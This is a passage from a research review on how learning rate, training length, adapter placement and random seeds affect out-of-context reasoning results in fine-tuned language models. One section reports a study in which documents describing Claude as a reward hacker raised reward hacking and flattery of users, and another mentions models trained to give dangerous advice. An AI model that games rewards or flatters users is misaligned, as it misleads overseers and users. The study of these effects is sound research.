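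Something similar happened in *Taken out of context* (2023), an early OOCR study that fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots and tested whether the models would behave as described. The dataset had 3,150 documents. OpenAI's GPT-3 models trained with batches of 8, or about 394 steps per epoch. Meta's LLaMA models trained with batches of 512 or 1,024, depending on the number of processors, and so took seven or four steps per epoch respectively. The learning rate for LLaMA was always 10⁻⁵. For GPT-3, the researchers used 40% of its undisclosed pretraining rate because this had worked on a simpler version of the task, and they did not tune it further.

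The largest GPT-3 model averaged about 36% over seven of these chatbot tasks and LLaMA-13B about 23%. Because the models were trained for different numbers of steps, this gap is very weak evidence about which is better at OOCR. Even among the LLaMA runs, steps per epoch differed by a factor of two, only because the available hardware led to two different batch sizes.

The number of distinct documents matters separately from the number of steps. In *Taken out of context*, repeating a single wording of each description did not work. The models needed many different wordings, so the researchers used 300 per chatbot. One epoch on 300 wordings and 300 epochs on one wording contain the same number of examples, but only the first encourages the model to learn what the wordings have in common. For inductive tasks, it also matters whether documents add new evidence or reword the same evidence. A tenth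 paraphrase of the distance from City 50337 to Santiago doesn't help narrow down where the city is, but the distance to Cairo does.

Batch size determines the number of steps per epoch, and it can also affect generalisation in other ways. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) studied a relative of OOCR. The training data contained definitions marked with one of two random tags, one of which was used for definitions consistent with the other data. The models later absorbed new definitions more readily if they carried the tag used for consistent definitions. When the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B to convergence at various batch sizes, this effect shrank as batches grew and practically vanished when one batch held almost the whole dataset.

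A theoretical reason to expect this is that small batches push training towards solutions on which different examples agree, and such solutions tend to generalise better. But performance on everything else also fell as the batches grew, so the researchers could not conclude that this push was the cause.

### Why rate and length have to vary together

If a researcher tries five learning rates with the same number of steps, the model may need more steps at the lowest rate. At the highest rate, it may have passed its best point halfway through. The sweep therefore finds only the best rate for that number of steps. Similarly, a sweep of training lengths at a fixed rate finds only the best length for that rate.

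Feng and colleagues avoided this by testing every combination of four learning rates and four training lengths, with five seeds for each of the 16 combinations. Here are OLMo's mean ranks for the animal of the new city, where guessing again gives about 9.5.

| Epochs | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 12 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
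| 16 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 4.4 |

After four epochs, the highest learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁵, gives results close to guessing and clearly worse than the lowest rate, but after 16 epochs it gives better results than the lowest. A researcher who had trained for only four epochs would have concluded that 3 × 10⁻⁵ destroys the ability, when much of it appears with longer training. After four epochs at this rate, the model had not learned its facts properly (its mean rank was 2.2), so in this case the problem does show in the training-task score.

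Longer training does not make up for a low rate, though. If the schedule is the same, 16 epochs at 10⁻⁶ allow the weights to move slightly further than four epochs at 3 × 10⁻⁶, but the score is 5.0 instead of 2.4. Going from eight epochs to 16 at the low rate changes almost nothing, probably because the model has already fitted its training data by then. Adam scales each step by the typical size of recent gradients, so when the gradients shrink quickly, the steps shrink too, and the weights move much less than the number of steps times the rate would allow. That product is useful for spotting large differences between experiments, but the rate and the number of steps are not interchangeable.

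If the learning rate falls during training, separate runs are needed to find out how well shorter training would work. A checkpoint at step 100 of a 1,000-step run has had a high rate throughout, while a run planned for 100 steps would have ended at a low one. Testing several checkpoints from one long run is cheaper, but it only shows how OOCR develops during that run.

### OOCR that appears early and lasts

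*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, found that most of the effect of training on these documents appeared near the start of training. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that violates the intent of the request. The researchers generated one set of documents claiming that Anthropic's model Claude always reward hacks, and another claiming that it never does. Both sets discuss reward hacking without giving examples of it. The researchers further trained several pretrained models on one set or the other for three epochs.

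In the largest model of one series, the share of responses that involved reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the first set and fell to 3.5% after training on the second. A change was visible at the first checkpoint, after 16 steps, and most of it had occurred by step 64. The set that describes Claude as a reward hacker has 149.9 million tokens, so at about 0.9 million tokens per step, three epochs take about 500 steps. By step 64 the model had trained on roughly 59 million tokens, or about 40% of the first epoch.

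So the model did not need to see any document twice, but it saw the same claims many times because the documents all elaborate on seven statements. We can therefore learn little from this example about how quickly a model would infer a latent that no document states.

Reward hacking peaked at step 64 in the models trained on the first set. Hu, Wright and colleagues suspect that the learning-rate schedule may be the cause, but they did not compare schedules. The effect lasted to the end of this stage of training, but later training of the kind that turns a model into an assistant weakened it and removed its most harmful forms.

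The models could also write out their reasoning in a scratchpad before answering, so the main results are about a broader ability than strict OOCR. In a separate test that required the models to answer political questions directly, the documents still affected how often the models told users what they wanted to hear, though not after every kind of later training.

### OOCR that appears early and disappears

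Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that some models learned to combine facts and then lost the ability without getting visibly worse at the training task. They trained small models from scratch on two invented worlds with 500 entities each. For both worlds, the models saw single facts, such as "the mother of a is b". For the first world only, they also saw sentences that combine two facts, such as "the birthplace of the mother of a is c". The OOCR score is accuracy on questions that combine two facts about the second world.

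Ordinary transformers almost never answered these questions correctly, so Zhang and Chen designed a model that runs the same layers twice and passes its intermediate answer from the first run to the second. They trained it for 3,000 epochs (120,000 steps) and reported peak and final accuracy for each seed. Peak accuracy is the highest average over any window of 250 epochs, and final accuracy is the average over the last 500 epochs.

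When the loss covered only the last word of each fact or question, the peak and the final level both averaged 0.99 over six seeds. When it covered every word, as in normal language-model training, the peak averaged 0.78 and the final level 0.49, with final levels ranging from 0.14 to 0.86 across seeds. Another version of the model, with four seeds, fell from 0.69 to 0.12. The main version still recalled every fact about the second world and could usually find the intermediate answer, but it had lost the step from there to the final answer.

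An experimenter who tested these models only at the end of training would have underestimated them, and in the worst seeds might have reported that they can hardly combine facts at all. Zhang and Chen also chose the best checkpoint for each seed, using half of the test questions to choose it and the other half to score it. The average score over the six seeds was 0.81, compared with 0.49 at the end of training. This method requires OOCR questions, because the training task can't be used to tell when to stop.

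Zhang and Chen tested whether the learning rate causes the decline by resuming four runs from epoch 2,000 with one setting changed each time. These runs used modified training targets, under which the decline also occurs. With the usual falling rate, the final levels averaged 0.72. Holding the rate at its epoch-2,000 value raised the average to 0.78, with clear gains in two seeds and small losses in the other two. Switching off weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights a little, helped three seeds and hurt the fourth badly. None of the changes removed the decline.

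With the modified targets, the decline disappeared when the model was not trained to predict the word that names the second relation in the combined sentences. With ordinary targets, the same change raised the peak and delayed the decline, but most seeds still ended low. The training objective therefore seems to be the main cause of the decline, and the optimiser settings affect how severe it gets.

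In one of their side experiments, which used a modified version of an earlier model called DiscoLoop and a simpler way of writing the facts, the learning rate schedule made a much larger difference. With a rate that fell along a cosine curve, two seeds ended at accuracies of 0.97 and 1.00. With a constant rate, accuracy reached 0.98 in one seed and 0.96 in the other at some point, but it swung widely between tests and ended at 0.43 and 0.13. The gap is large, though there were only two seeds. Both constant-rate runs were clearly able to do the task at some point in training, so their measured accuracy depended on when the researchers tested them.

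It is unclear how much of this applies to fine-tuned language models. The models here have about 3.4 million parameters, had no pretraining and trained for 3,000 epochs, whereas the GPT runs on inductive tasks lasted one to four epochs. Even so, an OOCR score could rise and then fall within a single epoch if longer training worsens the format problem seen in the parity task.

### OOCR that appears late

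A model can also generalise long after it has learned its training data, which researchers call grokking. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on facts about 2,000 invented entities and on two-hop sentences, which combine two of those facts. After about 14,000 steps, the model was over 99% accurate on the training data but had never scored above 9.2% on combinations it had not seen. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it was almost perfect on these too. Anyone who stopped training when the training accuracy levelled off would have concluded that the model could not combine facts in new ways.

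Their explanation is that two mechanisms can fit the training data. The model can memorise the answer to each combined question, or it can look up one fact and then the other. Memorising is faster to learn, but the model has to store every combination separately. Looking up two facts in turn requires storing less, so weight decay gradually favours it. If this is right, stronger weight decay should speed up grokking, and it did.

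The ratio of combined sentences to single facts in the training data also mattered. With 18 combined sentences per single fact, the model reached 96.7% on unseen combinations before it had finished fitting the training data, so there was little or no delay. Dataset size made little difference if this ratio stayed the same.

Grokking results support training for longer before giving up on OOCR less than they seem to, although they are often taken as a reason to do so. The model eventually mastered unseen combinations of facts, but those facts had appeared in other combinations during training, so these were held-out examples of the practised task. Wang, Yue and colleagues also tested the model on facts it had only seen singly, which is closer to a test of OOCR. The score on these stayed at zero, even when they extended training to two million steps.

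This appears to be because the model looks up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers. Training had never required the second set of facts in the upper layers, so the model did not store them there. The model did generalise to such facts, also after a long delay, when the task was to compare the attributes of two entities. In a comparison, neither lookup depends on the result of the other.

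Later work has mostly tried to overcome this limit by changing the model, as Zhang and Chen did by reusing the same layers for both lookups. They report that other groups have also got such looped models to combine facts seen only separately in training, when the training data contained many combined sentences per fact. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) is more sceptical about the benefit of training long enough for a model to grok. It found that, on data like the training data, a model that has not grokked already follows the same reasoning path as one that has. On this account, grokking connects memorised facts to an existing path, and a model that has grokked may still fail to use that path on new facts.

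None of these studies shows delayed OOCR in a fine-tuned pretrained language model. Testing for it would be hard, because 50 times the usual training could easily damage the older knowledge that the OOCR questions require.

### What the existing sweeps say about the working range

The sweep by Feng and colleagues is the best available evidence on how wide the working range of learning rates is. All four models they tested could answer the language questions at some rates, but the best rate differed between models. In the animal experiment, OLMo did best at 3 × 10⁻⁶, while Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B did best at 10⁻⁵, with mean ranks of 3.7, 6.1 and 4.6 after eight epochs. At OLMo's best rate, Qwen's mean rank was 6.8 instead of 4.6, which is substantially worse but still better than guessing.

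Whether the range of successful learning rates is narrow depends on the threshold for success. In the animal experiment, OLMo beat the researchers' control at all four rates after eight epochs, so by that standard the range covers at least 1.5 orders of magnitude. If success instead means a mean rank below 4.75, halfway between perfect and guessing, only 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ succeed after eight epochs, and the width is between 0.5 and 1.5 orders of magnitude. After 16 epochs, 3 × 10⁻⁵ also succeeds, so the width is at least 1. Gemma doesn't reach this threshold at any of the 16 settings. The threshold is arbitrary, but the width would depend on the length of training with any other threshold too.

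OOCR is sensitive to the learning rate here, but it doesn't vanish outside a narrow range. OLMo's score also declines gradually on both sides of its best rate. However, the sweep tested rates about half an order of magnitude apart, so it could have missed a sharp peak between two of them.

The other direct comparisons are smaller or further from the topic. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* varied the learning rate in small models, and Zhang and Chen compared schedules using two seeds for each. There are also sweeps for the reversal curse, in which models trained on "A is B" fail to learn that B is A.

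A search found no published sweeps of the learning rate or the number of epochs that measured OOCR on inductive tasks. The claim that inductive OOCR works only within a narrow range of learning rates therefore rests on analogy with deductive tasks and small models, and on whatever researchers have noticed in unpublished preliminary runs. *Connecting the Dots* also left open how many training examples a model needs.

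The analogy is loose. An eight-epoch run on the 20 facts about where people live takes at most 24 steps, while the GPT runs on inductive tasks took between 500 and 6,000. Feng and colleagues also trained nearly all of the model's weights, and LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than that kind of training. An inductive task could easily be more sensitive, because the model has to find the latent as well as use it, but it could also be less sensitive, because thousands of varied documents might discourage memorisation, unlike 20 short sentences.

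So it is a plausible guess that inductive tasks work only within a narrow range of learning rates. That is reason enough to try several rates, at more than one training length, before reporting that a model can't infer a latent. But it isn't enough to explain away a particular failure, and someone who thinks a failed replication used the wrong learning rate should find a rate at which it works.

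## LoRA, single-layer adapters, steering vectors and full fine-tuning

Whether a model shows inductive OOCR can also depend on which weights researchers train. The main evidence is *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (ICML 2025 workshop), in which Wang and colleagues found that a LoRA adapter on one layer of Gemma 3 12B could succeed on two inductive tasks where adapters on every layer failed. This result is good evidence that training fewer weights is better for OOCR only if each method ran at a suitable learning rate, because a rate that suits one method can be ten times too high for another.

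### One layer against all layers

Wang and colleagues used the Functions and Locations tasks from *Connecting the Dots* and two tasks about risk. In the simpler risk task, the model chooses between a safe and a risky option, and the training answers always favour the same kind of option. No example identifies the risky option. The OOCR questions are about the model's own attitude to risk. The other risk task adds the trigger described earlier.

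The researchers put rank-64 adapters only on the MLP blocks, which process each token separately. In the all-layer version, they adapted all three weight matrices in every MLP block, about 140 matrices in total. In the single-layer version, they adapted one matrix in one layer, trying many layers in turn. They ran five seeds.

| Task | Layer chosen | LoRA on that layer | LoRA on all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
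| Risky or safe choices | 22 | Works about as well as all layers | Works |
| Function 3x + 2 | 2 | High OOCR score, as in other early to middle layers | Negligible OOCR score |
| Location of Tokyo | 15 | Some OOCR, but only in layers 14 to 16 | Negligible OOCR score |
| Risk with a trigger | 22 | Worse than the original model | Worse than the original model |

### What the adapter learns

Wang and colleagues offer a simple explanation for the successes. For an input *x*, a LoRA adapter adds a multiple of BA*x* to the layer's output, so in principle it can add a different vector at every token. To check whether it does, they gave the trained models a training example and an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French fleet, recorded what the adapter added at the last 20 tokens of each, and compared the 40 vectors in pairs.

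Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The absolute cosine similarity between the vectors the adapter added was nearly always close to 1 in every task checked, which excludes the one with the trigger. The adapter was therefore adding vectors along a single line, whether the text was about an anonymous city or about Trafalgar. It could still add longer vectors in some places than in others, or reverse their direction, because cosine similarity ignores length and taking the absolute value removes the sign.

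They hypothesize that the original model already has an internal representation of Tokyo, or of caution, which it uses for many purposes, and that fine-tuning finds a vector that activates it. Adding the vector helps the model estimate distances and also lets it name the city, because both abilities use the same representation.

They tested this in two ways. First, they extracted the vector from the adapter, for example by averaging what the adapter added at the 20 tokens of the training example. They then removed the adapter and added the fixed vector to the original model. On 3x + 2, this was enough to cause OOCR. The extracted vectors did as well as the adapter in early layers, but overall their scores were lower and more variable. So a fixed vector accounts for much of what the adapter does on this task, but perhaps not all of it.

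The vector extracted in the risk task can also be partly interpreted from the words closest to it. For a model trained to avoid risk, these include "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages. For the Tokyo vector, the closest words make no obvious sense.

In the second test, the researchers trained a steering vector from scratch, with no adapter. On every task except the one with the trigger, the trained vectors did at least as well as LoRA. This is strong evidence that OOCR doesn't need a complicated change to the model. However, the researchers chose by hand where to add the vector. On Functions and Locations, they added it only at the tokens of the code name, and in the risk tasks only at the last token before the answer. A vector added only at the code name can change only what the model takes the code name to mean, so it can't learn shortcuts that depend on other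 words in the question. This may be part of why it generalises so well.

An obvious way to construct the vector is to subtract the model's activations for the code name from its activations for "London". Adding this difference in an early layer works, but the vectors that training finds have very low cosine similarity with it and also differ across seeds. Many directions must therefore have a similar effect, and it is unclear why.

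The account may also apply only to an easier version of the original tasks. Each of these Gemma models appears to have learned a single city or function, whereas GPT-3.5 learned five cities or 19 functions at once. An adapter trained on one code name can get the right answer by adding "Tokyo" everywhere, but what an adapter trained on five adds has to depend on the code name. Wang and colleagues compare their scores with the original model's, so a model that answered "Tokyo" for any code name would count as a success, though it would not under Treutlein and colleagues' stricter baseline.

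A constant vector can still have an effect that varies with the prompt. In the task with the trigger, a vector that Wang and colleagues always added at the last token made Gemma take risks only when the trigger was present. They suggest that the vector changes which earlier tokens the last token draws information from. Attention queries control this, and when the researchers restored the original model's queries in every layer, the trigger stopped working. A simple intervention might therefore also work for five cities, but they did not test that.

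### Whether training all layers causes overfitting

In a footnote, Wang and colleagues say that single-layer LoRA probably does better because it avoids overfitting to the training set. This is plausible, since all-layer LoRA trains about 140 times as many parameters, but "overfitting" could mean two things here. A model that memorised individual training examples would do badly on new distances to the hidden city, while one that learned a rule for distances without connecting the code name to Tokyo would do well on them. The paper gives scores on new training-task examples for the task with the trigger, but not for all-layer LoRA on Functions or Locations, so readers can't tell which happened, if either did.

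The learning rate could also be responsible. The paper names the optimiser, an 8-bit version of Adam, and describes the schedule, but it gives no learning rates and refers readers to the code for the remaining details. It doesn't mention a separate search for each method. If both versions ran at the same rate, all-layer training took much larger steps in terms of their effect on the model. Under Adam, each weight moves by roughly η against its gradient *gᵢ*, so one step changes the loss by roughly

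ΔL ≈ −η Σ |*gᵢ*|

where the sum runs over all the weights being trained. Adding more weights makes the sum larger, so a rate that is right for one matrix may be far too high for 140. All-layer LoRA might then show OOCR at a third or a tenth of the rate. The number of steps raises the same problem, because the all-layer version may fit the data sooner and spend the rest of the run past its best point.

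Besides covering more layers, all-layer LoRA adapts three matrices per block, while single-layer LoRA adapts one. Perhaps adapting one of the other two matrices makes shortcuts easier to learn. Adapting the same single matrix in every layer would have separated the effect of the number of layers from the effect of which matrices are adapted.

All-layer training doesn't always hurt performance. It worked on the simpler risk task, and Feng and colleagues got OOCR on a deductive task while training almost all of OLMo's weights. An earlier account of the risk experiments, *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness*, found a slight advantage for all-layer LoRA. It used rank-4 adapters and 288 questions. All-layer LoRA and adapters on single layers from about 18 to 28 both reached about 97% accuracy on new choices, but the single-layer models did slightly worse on questions about their own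 attitude to risk. In the later paper, which used rank 64, the best single layers did as well as all layers. The change is small and the questions may have differed, but it suggests that the ranking of the two methods is not very stable even where both succeed.

Finding the best layer also requires a search. Wang and colleagues plot scores for 24 layers on the Tokyo task, and the adapters succeed in three of them, so a layer picked at random from those 24 would fail seven times in eight. The chosen layers for 3x + 2, Tokyo and risky choices are 2, 15 and 22 respectively, so a layer that works on one task is a poor guess for another.

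As far as the paper shows, the single-layer method had at least 24 tries on Tokyo and the all-layer method had one. Taking the best of many noisy results also inflates the score. If all 24 layers were equally good and scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an average over five seeds would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. The best of the 24 averages would then be about 9 points too high by chance.

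The main result is unlikely to be luck, because neighbouring layers succeed together and the all-layer score is negligible rather than a few points lower. The objection is that the researchers searched one method's settings more thoroughly than the other's. Running all-layer LoRA on 3x + 2 and Tokyo at five or six learning rates, with several checkpoints per run, would largely settle whether this explains the result. If OOCR appeared at some rate, the published failure would be due to the settings used. The overfitting explanation would become much more plausible if OOCR appeared at none of the rates at which the model learns the training task.

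### Why the layer matters

We would also expect layers to differ for a reason unrelated to learning rates. A transformer processes each token one layer at a time, so if it retrieves a fact only in a late layer, few layers remain to use that fact in a further step. Feng and colleagues' experiment on where people live gave partial evidence for this, because freezing OLMo's first 24 layers spoiled the inference.

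Feng and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, in which the new fact supplies the second step of the inference. They trained OLMo on facts of the form "The mayor of London is Grace Miller" and asked for the mayor of the city that contains Tower Bridge. OLMo had already learned the first step, that Tower Bridge is in London. The table gives mean ranks, where lower is better.

| Layers frozen during training | Language of the person's city | Mayor of the landmark's city |
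|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no training) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

In the first three rows, the model recalled the new facts perfectly, but the inferences it could make depended heavily on which layers had learned them.

On the mayor questions, training only the last eight layers gave better OOCR than training all 32. This resembles the result on Gemma, but here the training-task scores are known to be equal. A likely reason is that when every layer can change, some of the learning goes into early layers, where it helps with recall but not with this inference. Feng and colleagues tested where ordinary training stores facts by training all the layers and then resetting the first 24 to their original weights. The mean rank on the mayor facts worsened from 0.00 to 0.95, while the mean rank on the landmark questions, which test the inference,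 barely changed, from 1.80 to 1.85.

Feng and colleagues used the learning rate that worked best in their sweep. They don't report repeating the layer-freezing experiment at other rates, and the best rate for training all 32 layers may not be the best for training only eight. But a bad rate probably doesn't explain the pattern, because freezing the first 24 layers ruined one kind of inference and improved the other at the same rate.

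Evidence from a different method also suggests that models retrieve fine-tuned facts in more than one place. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) taught four models synthetic facts about which actors appear together in which films. They then ran the original model but switched to the fine-tuned weights while it processed certain tokens. Switching at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer restored nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance, while switching everywhere else restored almost none. In some cases, switching at only one of the two places was enough.

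That study tested recall, not inference, but together with Feng and colleagues' results it suggests why location matters. If the model retrieves a fact while processing the name, later layers can use it for another step, whereas a model that retrieves it only just before answering can state the fact but may have no layers left to reason from it. Naming the city behind a code name, or a food eaten there, seems to need the earlier retrieval. This fits the success of layers 2 and 15 in Gemma, though nobody has tested whether it is the reason.

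### The tenfold difference in learning rates

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) reported about the same tenfold ratio between the best learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning that Thinking Machines later found. It also reported that LoRA was more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning.

The ratio is a good starting point, but researchers still need to search for the best learning rate. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 350,000 examples of written reasoning, comparing full fine-tuning with LoRA at the same learning rate and at ten times that rate. Training at the tenfold rate became unstable at higher ranks, and none of the LoRA versions did better than full fine-tuning. Each run took about two days, which helps explain why researchers often rely on a rule of thumb.

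The most careful recent comparison shows that the learning rates for two methods can be in the right ratio and still be wrong. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model (400 million parameters) to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. Following Biderman and colleagues, they set the learning rate to 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning. With 15 seeds per method, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%.

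Alderete and colleagues then tried six rates for each method, with five seeds per rate, and used a separate set of prompts to choose the best one. Both methods did best at a quarter of their original rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵ for LoRA and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning, so LoRA's rate was still ten times higher. But when they repeated the comparison at these rates, with 15 seeds each, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%. The 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within two percentage points of zero, which they had set in advance as the criterion for treating the methods as equivalent.

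LoRA gained more because its score depends more steeply on the learning rate. In the search, LoRA scored 3.4 points lower at its original rate than at its best rate, while full fine-tuning scored only 0.2 points lower. At five times the original rates, LoRA fell to 68.0% and full fine-tuning only to 83.2%. Two methods can therefore miss their best rates by the same factor and lose very different numbers of points. The better rate also reduced the standard deviation between LoRA seeds from about 2.0 points to 0.7.

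Comparisons between versions of LoRA have the same problem. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, LoRA-GA led at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ partly because its much larger initial gradients let it learn at a rate too low for standard LoRA. The ratios between the rates that different variants need seem to carry over from one experiment to another, at least sometimes. Lee and colleagues found that LoRA-GA needed rates more than ten times lower than standard LoRA in two quite different combinations of model and task. They suggest using known ratios to decide which rates to search.

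However, a ratio of learning rates is only meaningful if the LoRA scaling factor is the same. Wang and colleagues use a factor of 0.5, while Alderete and colleagues use α/√*r*, which comes to 16, so the same nominal learning rate means something very different in the two studies.

A learning rate that is sensible for LoRA may be too low for a steering vector, so steering vectors need their own learning-rate search. Wang and colleagues start them at a random direction with length 1. At a constant rate of 10⁻⁴, 1,000 steps of Adam can move each component by about 0.1, so a vector with 3,840 components, as in Gemma 3 12B, can move a distance of at most about 6. According to the interim report, the activations passed between layers in this model have a length of more than 3,000, so the report's experiments added the vector to the smaller output of the MLP block, where training seemed more stable.

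### What a fair comparison requires

To compare two methods fairly on OOCR, researchers should first run a separate learning-rate search for each. The searches should take about the same effort and extend far enough that the OOCR score falls at both ends. Alderete and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the ranking of two models can depend on how many settings researchers try for each. If researchers try single-layer LoRA on 24 layers, they should try a comparable number of learning-rate and training-length settings for all-layer LoRA.

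Alderete and colleagues could choose learning rates by accuracy on new examples of the training task, because they wanted to compare that ability. This isn't good enough for OOCR, as OLMo's results at different rates showed. Researchers have to choose the rate using OOCR questions, then compare the methods on different questions, or ideally different latents. For example, they might choose the rate with Paris and Tokyo as the hidden cities and compare the methods on Lagos and New York.

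Using the same questions to choose a learning rate and to measure the final result can produce an apparent gain by chance. In an earlier search, Alderete and colleagues chose LoRA's learning rate by its score on the final test, which seemed to improve LoRA by 1.0 to 1.3 points. They calculated that chance alone could have produced a gain of 1.0 points when they picked the best of several rates.

Comparisons should also match the methods on training-task score. Suppose a model trained with LoRA estimates distances to City 50337 with an average error of 280 kilometres and names the city half the time, while a fully fine-tuned model has an average error of 600 kilometres and names it a tenth of the time. Full fine-tuning may be worse at producing OOCR, or the fully fine-tuned model may just have learned less about the distances. Comparing checkpoints at which both models have an error of about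 300 kilometres would help distinguish these explanations.

A study should report results both with each method tuned separately for the best OOCR score and with the methods matched on how much they have learned. Separate tuning shows how much OOCR each method can produce, while matching shows whether one method gets more OOCR from the same amount of learning. A method that generalises less well at every stage would do worse in the matched comparison, but could still reach a higher OOCR score when tuned separately if it can train for much longer before it breaks down.

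Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, come closest to this design, although they measure a different kind of generalisation. They trained models to give dangerous advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave dangerous advice on others, such as home repairs. They varied the learning rate from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² and compared whole curves instead of single runs. If *p*_in is the rate of unsafe answers on the training subject and *p*_out the rate on another, they found approximately

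Φ⁻¹(*p*_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(*p*_in)

Here α is a constant, unrelated to LoRA's α, and Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into standard deviations of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β measures how much the behaviour spreads as the model learns it. Using β to compare methods across many levels of learning prevents a method from appearing to generalise less just because it learned less.

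In Qwen2.5-14B, the slopes for full fine-tuning and for LoRA at ranks from 1 to 256 differed by at most 0.13 on any subject. The choice of layers made a bigger difference. Training only the bottom three layers on medical advice gave a slope of 0.63 for home repairs, compared with 0.37 for the top three. If 50% of medical answers and 16% of repair answers were unsafe, an increase in the medical figure to 84% would raise the repair figure to about 36% with the bottom layers and 26% with the top ones.

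This is some evidence that the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning matters less than which layers are changed, but it may not apply directly to OOCR. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained models to flatter users instead, the choice of layers made almost no difference, so the pattern depends on the behaviour. They also list only one seed. Changing the learning rate mostly moved their models along a single line, so the score on the training subject predicted the score elsewhere, whereas OLMo's score on facts did not predict its score on inferences. If inductive OOCR behaves like OLMo's deductive task, small differences between methods in unsafe advice are weak evidence of how much the methods differ in OOCR.

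No published study appears to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning on an inductive OOCR task while tuning each method's learning rate separately and matching their scores on the training task. The two methods may give different results, as they did in subliminal learning, where the effect disappeared under full fine-tuning. With a suitable learning rate, a fully fine-tuned model could quite possibly name Tokyo as reliably as a model with an adapter on layer 15, but nobody seems to have tested this.

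## Random seeds and runs that disagree

Runs with the same settings can give different results, so a researcher who trains only one model per setting can't tell a bad setting from an unlucky run. Few OOCR studies have measured how much results vary between runs, so some of the best evidence comes from other kinds of training.

### Where the variation comes from

The training data can also change from run to run. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave the famous people in the data new aliases for every run, generated new tags, and divided the people into groups again. GPT-3.5's trouble with function names beginning with "py" suggests that such choices can affect the result.

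The order of the data and the starting values of the adapter also vary, and researchers disagree about which matters more. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) describes studies that reached opposite conclusions, and another that found that changing a single bit of the starting weights makes runs disagree as much as changing everything. Jordan replicated this last result, although it depended on the length of training. If fine-tuning behaves the same way, fixing the data order will not make runs much more alike, because any remaining difference will grow about as large as if the order had varied too.

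Even the same seed can give different results on different hardware. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer of about 12,000 parameters to add numbers modulo 10 and counted a run as successful if its accuracy on unseen sums reached 70%. Ootani trained with 300 seeds, once on one processor thread and once on four, which changes only the order of the additions. The outcome changed for 49 seeds, but 21 went from success to failure and 28 from failure to success, so the number of successes rose only from 74 to 81. This task is not OOCR, and whether large models are equally sensitive is unknown.

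Evaluation can also add randomness, because a model sampled at a temperature above zero may answer the same question differently each time. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measured harmful answers from groups of five models that differed only in their training seed. At temperature 0.7, scores in the most extreme group ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. This gap reflects both differences between the models and chance in sampling their answers. OOCR researchers can avoid the sampling randomness by measuring the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.

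OOCR results may also depend on which pretraining checkpoint is fine-tuned. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) fine-tuned different checkpoints on the Functions and Locations tasks and found that OOCR varied between them. The researchers conjecture that the internal representations OOCR needs can suddenly break or recover during pretraining. If so, a published model that fails at OOCR might have succeeded if fine-tuning had started from a slightly earlier checkpoint.

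### Estimating the sources separately

A nested design can divide up the total variation between runs. The researcher draws several datasets, trains several models on each, and evaluates each model several times. The score is then

y = μ + D + T + E

where μ is the overall average, D the effect of the dataset, T the effect of the other random choices in training, and E the effect of sampling at evaluation. If the three effects are independent, their variances add up to the total.

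For example, suppose a researcher draws five datasets, trains four models on each and evaluates every model three times.

- Repeated evaluations of the same model have a variance of 9, so E has a standard deviation of 3 points.
- The average scores of models that share a dataset have a variance of 103. Evaluation noise accounts for 9/3 = 3 of this, which leaves 100 for T, a standard deviation of 10 points.
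- The averages for the five datasets have a variance of 51. The differences between models account for 103/4, or about 26, which leaves about 25 for D, a standard deviation of 5 points.

Training randomness then accounts for about three quarters of the total variance, and running the evaluation more often would be a waste of time. But five datasets give only a rough estimate of D.

To separate the effects of data order and initialisation, a researcher can combine each of, say, four orders with each of four initialisations, which takes 16 models. The two effects may not separate cleanly. Yang and Park did this for pretraining, using the initialisations and data orders of ten of their small models. A model's original score predicted neither how its initialisation did with other data orders nor how its data order did with other initialisations, so high scores came from the particular combination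 of the two.

They also fine-tuned seven of their pretrained models with 14 data orders each. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except for models on the borderline between generalising and failing. If large language models behave similarly, a researcher who fine-tunes one published model with many seeds will often find that the runs agree, and may wrongly conclude that the result would hold for other models.

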